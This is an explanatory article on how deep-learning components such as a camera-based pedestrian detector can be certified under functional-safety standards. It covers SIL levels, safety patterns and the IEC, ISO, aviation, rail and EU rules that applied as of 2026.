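# Certifying deep learning in safety-critical systems: safety patterns, stages and evidence

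## What does certifying a safety function involve, and why does deep learning not fit?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly, including when something in it fails. One example is a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything. The example comes from *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's short guide to its own standard. Most functional-safety standards in industry, rail and road vehicles are based on IEC 61508. Certification is written confirmation by an outside party that a product, process or service meets the requirements set for it, according to the common definition used in *How to Certify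 Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021).

Engineers turned to deep learning for tasks they could not solve with hand-written rules, above all recognizing people and objects in camera images. The safety standards were written for software that people specify and then write line by line. A neural network learns from examples, and nobody writes down the rule it follows. To certify one, engineers must either meet the existing requirements indirectly or change them, and they have tried both.

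### From hazard to certificate

Certification starts with a hazard, a potential source of harm. The IEC guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which operators lift to clean the blade. Engineers analyse the hazard and derive a safety function, an action the system must perform to keep the hazard from causing harm. Here, when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable this function must be. It covers how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often operators lift the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. Worse injuries and more frequent exposure require a higher safety integrity level (SIL), the grade of rigour that the function needs. In the guide's example, the blade's safety function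 needs SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, from the switch on the cover through the circuit to the brake.

IEC 61508 has four such levels and ties each to a band of dangerous failures per hour. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), reproduces the bands below from the standard. They apply to functions that run continuously or are called on at least once a year. The last column converts the upper limit of each band into operating time.

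| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |

Functions needed less than once a year have their own scale, the probability of failing when needed, which must be below 1 in 10 for SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think building and operating such a reliable function is unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions are SIL 4.

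Other sectors use their own grades. From least to most demanding, cars use ASIL A to D and aviation uses DAL E to A. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) puts the target for the most critical systems at around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years. The scales do not convert into each other. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, an article for the automation industry, warns suppliers that SIL 3 is not a direct equivalent of ASIL D, and that a part certified in one sector will need a formal gap analysis before it enters another.

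Independent reviewers assess the work as the engineering proceeds. They read the main documents, interview the team, and check whether the methods fit the standard and whether anyone has missed anything. Lundteigen explains that in the process industry, one such review must take place before start-up and others at regular intervals during operation.

Who certifies a safety function, and what the certificate covers, depends on the sector. Manufacturers of sensors and controllers get SIL certificates for their products from companies such as TÜV or Exida. Plant owners then build safety functions from certified products and remain responsible for the whole. Railways use independent safety assessors, and Bureau Veritas' *Railway & Mobility Certification* lists rolling stock, signalling and control-command systems among what its assessors evaluate. In aviation, a public authority grants approval.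 Carmakers in the United States largely certify their own vehicles. A certificate for a component such as a camera doesn't establish that the car using it will brake in time.

### Random failures and systematic faults

The SIL bands are only part of the requirement. The calculation behind them deals with random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out or a memory bit flipping. Nobody can predict when one of these will happen to a given part, but across thousands of identical parts they happen at a fairly stable rate. Engineers can use that rate and ordinary probability theory to calculate how often these failures will make the whole design fail.

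Systematic faults, by contrast, enter during specification, design or training, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work, mentions conditions such as a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incomplete data from a sensor. Software has only systematic faults. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes a view it considers widespread, that a program behaves randomly only if its inputs are random or the electronics it runs on are faulty.

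For systematic faults, IEC 61508 prescribes methods, more strictly at higher SILs, to keep the effect of any remaining faults negligible. Its tables grade each technique as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. Documenting every development step is mandatory at all levels, but the documentation can be modest at SIL 1 and must be highly effective at SIL 4. The standard makes no recommendation on computer-aided checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 1 and 2, but highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4.

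These methods are organized around the V-model, which lays out development in the shape of a V. Down the left arm, engineers turn the safety requirements into a software specification, an architecture, a system design, module designs and finally code. Up the right arm, they test the modules, then the modules together, then the system, and finally validate the result against the requirements. The tests at each level check the work against the document at the same height on the left. Traceability links the two arms, so a reviewer can pick any requirement and find the code that implements it and the test that covers it. Lundteigen, for example, traces the requirement that the software must shut down a reactor on high pressure to a named pressure transmitter, an input card and a channel number.

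### A camera that brakes for pedestrians

The example used from here on is a car with a forward-facing camera. A neural network checks each image for pedestrians, and if it finds one in the car's path, the system commands emergency braking. The operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, might be country roads in daylight at up to a certain speed.

An open-source research version of this function is called SMIRK. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes it as driver assistance for rural roads. It is a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, and its developers insist that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes two errors that SMIRK's network can make. It can miss a pedestrian who is there (a false negative) or report one who is not (a false positive). The driver can still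 brake after a miss, but a false report makes the car brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may run into it. Both errors therefore need a limit, and making the network quicker to report pedestrians will usually reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. During training, a program feeds the network images in which people have marked the pedestrians, measures how far the output is from the marks, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Two training runs produce different networks because parts of the process are random, for instance the starting weights and the order of the images. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car. Using the frozen network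 on new images is called inference. The network takes an image and outputs boxes around presumed pedestrians, each with a score. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that an ordinary frozen network is deterministic, meaning identical input gives identical output. Systems that keep learning while in use are a harder case, and almost everything below concerns frozen ones.

### Where the V-model breaks

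The first problem is at the top of the V, in the specification. No document defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the training examples have to. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that the data specify the correct functioning of a learned component, and that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible camera image. An assumption of smoothness fills the gaps, meaning that the network should respond to an input between two training examples with an output between their labels. But the network may just as well have learned a rule that nobody intended. The report mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Such a classifier has no bug in the usual sense, because its code is correct and it fits its "specification", the training set, very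 well.

Deep networks also lack traceability, because a weight does not correspond to any requirement. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) examined how machine learning affects the main activities of the V-model. They noted that engineers can hardly find the root cause of a network's wrong output, so they cannot show that they have removed it. They also noted that when engineers retrain the network to fix one error, they cannot confine the effects of the change, so they must validate the whole system again.

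Tests based on the structure of the code also fit neural networks poorly. The aviation software standard DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome. This suits hand-written braking code, where the behaviour is in the branches, such as a rule to brake if the obstacle is nearer than a set distance and the closing speed is above a set limit. The program that runs a neural network has hardly any branches that concern pedestrians. A single image executes nearly all of the code, even if the weights are random, so full coverage is easy to reach and gives almost no evidence of what the network has learned. Choosing test inputs by class and boundary value, another standard method, also fails because it needs a specification that defines the classes and boundaries.

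The deepest conflict concerns the distinction between random and systematic failures. If a frozen network misses a man in a dark coat under a bridge, it will miss him every time it processes the same image, so the fault is systematic by definition. Yet nobody can list all the images on which the network fails or remove the faults one by one through review. Developers can offer only a statistic, such as a miss rate on a test set. The standards accept statistics as evidence for hardware but rely on development methods for software, so they don't provide the statistical treatment of systematic faults that a network needs. Morikawa and Matsubara read current standards as forbidding or strongly discouraging safety requirements with probabilistic behaviour, as well as any design with an explicit probability of failing to meet a requirement.

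Sources differ on how strictly the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 restricts artificial intelligence. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI. Morikawa and Matsubara cite its table of software techniques, which lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended". By Lundteigen's own account of the grades, a developer may still use a technique with that label if there is a justification for it. The milder reading seems more accurate, though it may help developers little, since a justification would have to make up for everything the V-model normally supplies. Documents written for AI, including ISO/IEC TR 5469, have appeared since.

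In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that software of any kind belonged in safety systems. Relays were easy to understand, but faults in a program could stay hidden for a long time until some operating condition triggered them. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, addressed these doubts by requiring software that people can read, check and trace. Trained neural networks are hard to reconcile with that requirement.

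### What a missed frame amounts to

Suppose the camera delivers 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network misses the pedestrian in 1 image out of 1,000. With a pedestrian constantly in view, the network misses 36 frames an hour. The upper limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, a figure 36 million times smaller. Such comparisons are common in the literature. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast the 99% accuracy considered excellent in ordinary AI work with the rates that safety standards demand.

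The comparison is a fair warning, but it mixes units. A dangerous failure is a failure of the safety function, meaning the car should have braked and did not, or braked too late. A missed frame leads to one only if a pedestrian is in the car's path and close enough to matter, and the following frames do not correct the miss. At 50 km/h the car moves about 1.4 metres between frames, so a single miss leaves only slightly less distance for braking. The driver may also react.

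Safety therefore depends on whether misses come in runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking comes too late once the network has missed the same person in five consecutive frames, which is half a second. If each miss were independent of the last, such runs would begin about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ times an hour, which is well within the limit for SIL 4. But suppose that after one miss the network also misses the next frame nine times out of ten. This is plausible, because a tenth of a second later the same person is standing in the same shadow. The average is still 36 missed frames an hour, but the misses now come in clumps, and more than two clumps an hour last five frames or longer. That is far too often even for SIL 1. The same miss rate can thus produce results nearly eleven orders of magnitude apart. A test report that gives only the miss rate per frame omits what an assessor most needs to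 know, which is how often long runs of misses occur.

### Safety patterns

Engineers have looked for reusable ways to work around the V-model when a component cannot follow it. A safety pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring safety problem, together with its assumptions and the evidence it requires. Gleirscher and Kugele, who surveyed two decades of work on patterns, trace the idea to building architecture and then software engineering, where authors catalogued solutions using a fixed template: context, problem, solution and consequences.

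Patterns for certification come in two kinds. An architectural pattern is a reusable arrangement of components, such as a network paired with a monitor that checks it at run time and triggers a safe reaction when needed. An argument pattern is a reusable template for the claims and evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The template might include the claim "system S is free of hazard H", where S and H are placeholders, and list the support that the claim needs.

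Morikawa and Matsubara, who work in the Japanese car industry and at Nagoya University, compiled an early collection of five "technical safety concepts" for learned components. Unlike other collections, theirs links each entry to clauses of existing standards, so a developer can show an assessor something familiar. They also scored each concept from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining, where a lower total is better.

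| Concept | Clauses it builds on | What the developer must show | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | IEC 61508-2, 7.4; ISO 26262-4, clause 6; ISO 13849-1, 6.2.5 | Monitor independent of the network and developed to the full integrity level | 7 |
| Redundant networks | ISO 26262-5, Figure B.2 | Three or more networks, diverse and sufficiently independent | 11 |
| Assessed development process | IEC 61508-3, 7.4.2.12 and 7.4.2.13; ISO 26262-2, 6.4.12 | A record of every practice in the learning process, open to independent review | 7 |
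| Measured rate of dangerous failures | IEC TS 62998-1, clause 5 | Output within a safe range with the probability that the level requires | 5 |
| Proven in use | IEC 61508-3, 7.4.2.12; ISO 26262-8, clause 14; ISO 13849-1, Table 7 | A long record of use with identical software and hardware | 5 |

The first two are architectural patterns. The other three are closer to argument patterns, since they don't change the design but describe what would justify trusting the network as it is.

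A monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL that the network would have needed, and the network no longer counts as safety-related, provided that the developers have analysed and removed the ways in which one cause could disable both. The case for redundancy is weaker because it relies on a figure in ISO 26262-5 that classifies hardware faults. The figure treats three or more independent faults together as safe enough to need no further measure, and Morikawa and Matsubara think that simultaneous errors in three networks might qualify. They concede that it is an open technical problem whether the error rates of networks can be reduced to those of hardware parts, and that each network may still need the measures against systematic faults required at the original level.

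For the measured failure rate they borrow a formula from a specification for safety-related sensors:

*P* > 1 − *L*/*D*

Here *P* is the probability that the output lies within the safe range, *L* is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and *D* is the number of demands per hour. If *L* is 10⁻⁷, the upper limit of SIL 3, and there are four demands an hour, the output may be unsafe on no more than 2.5 of every 100 million demands, which is also the figure they quote for SIL 3. The formula gives developers a clear target but does not help them reach it. A pedestrian detector that failed in one encounter out of 1,000 would have a failure rate 40,000 times the permitted one.

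The assessed process lacks a full replacement for the missing specification, consistency checks and testing of the network's internals. The authors hoped that techniques for explaining a network's decisions could fill this gap, but each of the four they examined only partly helps with one or more of these tasks. Proven in use requires the software to stay identical down to the binary, for a year or longer under IEC 61508, so a developer who retrains the network has to start again from nothing. In the scoring, this ban on changes adds 3 points, as many as an expensive piece of hardware adds elsewhere. The totals are rough judgements by two authors and are weak evidence of which concept would pass an assessment.

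Suppose a supplier has used the monitoring pattern for pedestrian braking in a passenger car and wants to reuse it in a delivery van. The structure of camera, network, monitor and path to the brakes stays the same. The assumptions also carry over, for instance that the monitor and the network do not share a power supply, as do obligations such as analysing common causes and developing the monitor to the full integrity level. But the evidence from the car does not carry over, because the van's camera sits higher, its brakes take longer to stop a loaded vehicle, and the developers have probably retrained the network on new images. Someone has to measure again how many of this network's dangerous errors this monitor catches in time, and look again for causes that could disable both.

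Reusing a pattern saves the work of inventing the argument and lowers the risk of forgetting a part of it. It is less certain whether reuse also makes systems safer, because Gleirscher and Kugele found little research on how patterns improve the safety claims engineers make for a whole system.

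## Which standards and rules apply, and what do they require?

The supplier of a pedestrian detector has to find out which documents an assessor or a public authority will apply to it. A law binds everyone who sells the product. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Certification companies can certify a product against a standard, but not against guidance. A draft can still change, but engineers often have to design to one because the final version will be published before their product reaches the market. In October 2026, most of the technical documents written for AI are guidance or drafts, while the standards that assessors normally certify against are still based on the assumption that somebody wrote the code by hand.

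ISO and IEC publish most of these documents and label them by type. An International Standard has passed a full round of national votes. A Technical Specification (TS) or Publicly Available Specification (PAS) may also contain requirements, but committees publish these while the subject is still developing and must review them within a few years. A Technical Report (TR) contains only information. None of these documents is law, and IEC does not itself certify anything.

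### Industry: a new edition that relies on an unfinished document

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is in force, and assessors certify against it until the third edition is published. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of Part 1 of that edition. National committees voted on it between February and May 2025. IEC's 2026 summary of Part 1 lists 13 November 2026 as the close of the final vote, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

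According to the draft's introduction, nobody can in general calculate the probability of a systematic failure, but a developer who has met all the requirements may still claim the target failure rate for the safety function. Software certification therefore relies on following the prescribed process rather than measuring the failure rate. A developer who can't follow that process for a neural network has to support the claimed rate in some other way.

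The draft adds one item on AI to the standard's scope. The standard applies to algorithms of "software technology class I", and to those of class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The classes grade AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them, and a deep network that interprets camera images is unlikely to qualify for class I. For class III, the draft only notes that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm. A supplier could therefore have a valid SIL certificate for a processor but none for the class III network running on it.

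The new edition contains few AI requirements of its own. IEC's summary describes the change as a clarification of scope with references to external guidance. Several general changes to Part 3, the software part, would affect a team that trains networks. IEC lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and for offline support tools, and the edition gathers the traceability requirements into a table of activities that run through the whole software life cycle. Under the regression testing requirement, a developer who retrains the detector would need to repeat the old tests on the new weights. A training framework would plausibly count as an offline tool, since it produces the weights used in the product. Part 1 also gains binding minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess the work.

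To show conformity with the draft, a developer must demonstrate that the work meets the objectives of every clause. One permitted way to do this is a safety case, which is useful for a neural network because the developer can use it to explain how unusual evidence supports a familiar objective. A developer who uses a safety case must still meet every objective.

Two companion documents deal with AI directly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It divides the realization of an AI system into three stages and explains how to derive acceptance criteria for each. One annex discusses how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. It also describes what makes verification difficult, such as the lack of a prior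 specification and the difficulty of separating one behaviour of a network from the rest. The document is informative, meaning it offers guidance rather than requirements, and Nemko, a certification company, confirms that nobody can certify a product under TR 5469 alone.

TS 22440 is meant to turn this advice into requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing the series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, specifies that developers must use Part 1 alongside the applicable functional-safety standard, so it won't be an alternative to IEC 61508.

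The TS 22440 series is still in draft. The committee vote on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. The latest dated entries for Parts 1 and 2 record their registration as projects on 6 May 2024, but both have probably advanced since, because the examples in Part 3 depend on them. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of Class II systems to requirements they can't yet buy. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 did not list TS 22440 among its normative references, the documents whose content forms part of its requirements. The editors may have corrected this since.

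IEC 61508 is also not harmonised under any EU directive (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025). A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, the product is legally presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. Machine builders get this benefit from sector standards such as ISO 13849-1. A certificate under IEC 61508 is good evidence of careful engineering, but the manufacturer still has to show separately that the product complies with the law.

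### Road: three standards for one missed pedestrian

ISO 26262 is the car industry's functional safety standard. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers usually write it into their contracts with suppliers, so a supplier can rarely ignore it. The current edition dates from 2018, and the revision was still at the working-draft stage in March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*.

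A driver-assistance system can cause harm without any malfunction. For example, low sun may reduce the contrast in an image until the detector misses a person, even though the camera, processor and program all work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such functional insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They then improve the function or restrict its use, and test for both known conditions and ones they haven't thought of.

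ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts two standards to the AI elements of a vehicle. It tailors or extends the clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and builds on ISO 21448 for insufficiencies.

Which standards apply when a system misses a pedestrian depends on the cause. If a memory fault flips a bit in one of the network's weights, the hardware measures of ISO 26262 apply, such as error-correcting memory. If low sun prevents the camera from capturing the pedestrian clearly, the developer must treat the low sun as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. If the network misses people in low sun because the training set contained few such images, ISO 21448 still applies, but the developer also needs ISO/PAS 8800 to trace the problem to the dataset and set a requirement for the data. ISO/PAS 8800 provides a causal model for this purpose, which links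 root causes to errors and their effect on safety.

These categories can overlap. Suppose a contractor has labelled hundreds of pedestrians as lamp posts. Engineers used to ISO 26262 would call this a systematic development fault, while SOTIF specialists would call its result a functional insufficiency. The causal model lets the project record both without having to choose one term.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. The specification covers both AI that performs a function and AI used as a safety mechanism. Hazard analysis falls under the vehicle-level standards, so a developer needs safety requirements already assigned to the AI system before applying ISO/PAS 8800. For some simple AI technologies, ISO considers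 ISO 26262 sufficient on its own.

The specification adds a good deal of paperwork, because each clause from 7 to 15 ends with a set of work products, the documents and results that a project has to deliver.

| Clause | Subject | Matter covered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management | An AI safety life cycle that allows for repeated rounds of development |
| 8 | Assurance argument | Context, categories of evidence, quantitative targets, evaluation of the argument |
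| 9 | Safety requirements | Definition of the input space, limits on faulty outputs, metrics and thresholds |
| 10 | Design | Choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures |
| 11 | Data | Safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance of datasets |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Component tests, integration, virtual and physical tests, safety-related performance |
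| 13 | Safety analysis | Analysis of the AI system, including the results of its tests |
| 14 | Operation | Field data, periodic review of the argument, retraining and re-approval |
| 15 | Tools | Confidence in AI frameworks and other development software |

The data clause differs most from ordinary software engineering, because it gives a dataset its own life cycle, much like code. In the dataset safety analysis, the team would work out how a gap in the images could cause the detector to miss a person. For example, if nearly all the people in the training images stand on city pavements, a detector meant for country roads may not recognize someone walking on the verge. The team would then write a requirement for more rural images, collect them, and check that the finished dataset meets the requirement.

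ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building a safety argument specific to each project, rather than a checklist with limits to meet. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Two suppliers could therefore conform with very different evidence, and much depends on how well the assessor can judge an argument about machine learning. The document has a conformity clause that an assessor can certify against, but a certificate would mean little without the supporting argument.

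Sandeep Kumar Bomthapalli, a functional-safety architect who designs automotive chips, takes a stricter view in *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026). He reads ISO 8800 as requiring teams to enforce the boundaries of the operational design domain while the car is driving, and to show safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. He warns that vehicles due in 2027 and 2028 are already in their architecture phase, when it is still cheap to add a monitor or a second sensor. His practical advice is sound, but his explanation of why ISO 26262 falls short is less convincing. He says that machine learning breaks the assumption that the same input gives the same output, but a frozen network normally satisfies that assumption. ISO 26262 falls short because the network's specification is missing.

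UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, first published in 2020 by the American standards organization UL. The developer must produce a safety case for the whole product and have it assessed independently. The standard has long lists of topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for a network. Pedestrian braking that only assists a driver falls outside its intended use, though a team working on such a system can still use the lists to check for omissions.

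None of these documents gives permission to sell a car. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each vehicle type, and UN Regulation No. 152 sets tests for automatic emergency braking in passenger cars. The detector must help the car pass those tests, but passing with a limited set of standard targets provides little evidence of how well it detects the variety of people on a real road.

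### Aviation: from design assurance to learning assurance

Aircraft makers normally show that their software complies with the rules by following DO-178C, a standard whose code-coverage tests are poorly suited to neural networks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are adapting these established principles to software that learns from data and do not intend to replace them.

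EASA is further along in writing rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025. It sets out general rules for AI assurance, human interaction with AI and ethical use, and covers AI that supports a human or shares a task with one. The comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a new issue of its concept paper, which extends the work to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and a higher level of automation. Applicants can use the first proposal and the concept paper to prepare a project, but neither is binding yet.

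The central idea of the concept paper is learning assurance. In conventional design assurance, developers show through planned, documented steps that they have found and corrected errors in requirements and code. Learning assurance extends this to errors in a learning process. In the 2024 issue, the aim of learning assurance is a system that meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient guarantees of generalization (performance on inputs it has never seen) and robustness. EASA draws the process as a W, in which a second V, for the trained model, follows the first.

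For a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach, the development team starts with the requirements assigned to the network and describes the conditions in which it will work, such as the range of distances, approach angles, runway types and weather. These conditions become requirements for the data. The team collects and labels images, keeps separate sets for training, validation and final testing, and checks that the data are correct and cover the stated conditions. Before training, it records its choice of model, training method and measures of success. After training, it evaluates the network on the held-back images, measuring average accuracy and how much small changes in the input affect the result.

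This completes the first V, but the trained network is still a model on a development computer. To run it on board, engineers usually have to convert it, often by rounding the weights so that a smaller processor can handle them, and this may change its answers near a decision boundary. In the second V, they therefore implement the model on the target hardware and verify that it still has the properties shown after training. The team then verifies the network against its original requirements, and the data and learning process are independently rechecked.

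Learning assurance restores some traceability. A reviewer still can't trace a requirement to a particular weight, but can trace it to a data requirement, to the images collected for it, and to results on held-back images of the same kind. The process also allows a specification to include a statistical level of performance, which conventional software standards do not readily allow. It does not specify how high that level must be for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, or how many images are needed to demonstrate it.

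Two industry standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly developing a more detailed process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. It concentrates on models that are trained before installation and then frozen, and it adds requirements for data and models to the existing processes for aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware. If the authorities recognize it as an acceptable means of compliance, applicants will have an agreed list of what to deliver instead of negotiating one for every project.

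The FAA has no comparable rule proposal. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a policy document that separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses. When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing airworthiness rules do not address adequately, the FAA can impose special conditions on that design. These conditions are binding but apply only to that project, so an American applicant may face binding requirements well before any general AI rule exists.

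### Rail: no ban, but no route through the software standards

European railway suppliers have long developed signalling software to EN 50128 and software for trains to EN 50657. EN 50716, published in 2023, combines the two. All three standards are designed for hand-written software. They require the supplier to produce requirements, design documents and test reports, which an independent assessor checks for the required safety integrity level (SIL).

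EN 50128 marks AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 1 to 4, and IEC 61508 has a similar entry. The entry covers programs that use AI to predict or correct faults while a system is running, not those that recognize a person on the track. It therefore doesn't forbid a neural network that processes camera images, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on neural networks. It also doesn't help anyone certify such a network. The practical obstacle is that a supplier can't fill in the rest of the tables for a component that has no written algorithm.

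EU law also permits novel railway technology. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, a railway company or supplier planning a significant technical change must identify the hazards and have an independent body assess how it manages them. The company or supplier may rely on a recognized code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. No code of practice covers a deep network for obstacle detection, and a comparable system with a good record will be hard to find, which leaves explicit risk estimation. Where a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident with many victims, the regulation's design target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, which a developer has little hope of demonstrating by tests alone.

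### European law on AI and machinery

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A safety component of a product is high-risk when the product falls under one of the safety laws listed in the Act's first annex and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The provider must set up risk management, control data quality, write technical documentation, enable automatic logging and human oversight, and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

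The annex has two lists. The Act's duties apply directly to products on the first list, which in the version adopted in 2024 includes machinery and lifts. Cars, trains and aircraft are on the second list. For these, the Commission must instead take the duties into account when it writes future rules under each sector's own laws. The supplier of the pedestrian detector therefore doesn't have to prepare an AI Act file for the car today, but should expect similar requirements in future vehicle approval rules.

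*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products and gives manufacturers a year more than the original text did. The law postponed the duties partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready.

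The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must involve a notified body, an officially designated assessor, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A machine that contains such a safety system needs the same assessment. Manufacturers must also supply a risk assessment, technical documentation and a declaration of conformity. For machinery with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

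It is debatable whether a frozen network is "self-evolving", because its behaviour evolved during training but stays fixed in the customer's factory. If the term covers only systems that keep changing in use, the manufacturer of a camera that stops a robot arm could assess it without a notified body. Under the 2024 version of the AI Act, that reading could also take the camera out of the high-risk category, which depends on third-party assessment. A manufacturer who relies on this reading risks a dispute with the authorities after the machines are on the market. The overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation was also contested in the 2026 amendments, so machine builders need to work from the consolidated texts.

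### The documents compared

The table gives the position in early October 2026, or at the latest date known for drafts.

| Sector | Document | Status | Main new demand for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Certifiable standard | None specific to networks; the full software process applies |
| Industry | IEC 61508, third edition | Draft; final vote due to close 13 November 2026 | Class II only together with TS 22440 |
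| Industry | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance, 2024 | None binding; suggests acceptance criteria for three stages |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | Drafts; vote on Part 3 closed April 2026 | AI requirements for use alongside a safety standard |
| Road | ISO 26262 | Certifiable standard, 2018; revision in working draft | Control of malfunctions, including hardware faults under the network |
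| Road | ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, 2022 | Search for conditions in which a working function is unsafe |
| Road | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Assurance argument and dataset life cycle |
| Road | UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published 2020 | Safety case for a product without human supervision |
| Aviation | EASA's first AI proposal | Draft; comments closed March 2026 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics |
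| Aviation | EASA's concept paper | Guidance; new issue June 2026 | Learning assurance |
| Aviation | ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Process for data and frozen models |
| Aviation | FAA roadmap | Policy, 2024 | None binding; separates learned from learning AI |
| Rail | EN 50128, EN 50657 and EN 50716 | Certifiable standards | No dedicated route; the full software process applies |
| Rail | Regulation 402/2013 | Binding EU law | Explicit risk estimate where no code of practice or similar system exists |
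| Several | AI Act | Binding EU law; duties for AI in products from 2 August 2028 | Data governance, logs, oversight and robustness for high-risk systems |
| Machinery | Regulation 2023/1230 | Binding EU law; applies from 20 January 2027 | Notified body for self-evolving safety components |

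## How do the demands rise with the model and with reliance on it?

A pedestrian warning and an automatic brake can contain the same neural network, but an assessor will want far more evidence for the brake. Such systems differ on three separate scales, which people often merge into one that runs from simple and harmless AI to complex and dangerous AI. Model complexity covers the number of weights, the richness of the input, and whether people can understand what the model has learned. Reliance is how far the safety function depends on the model's output. Severity is how much harm the hazard could do.

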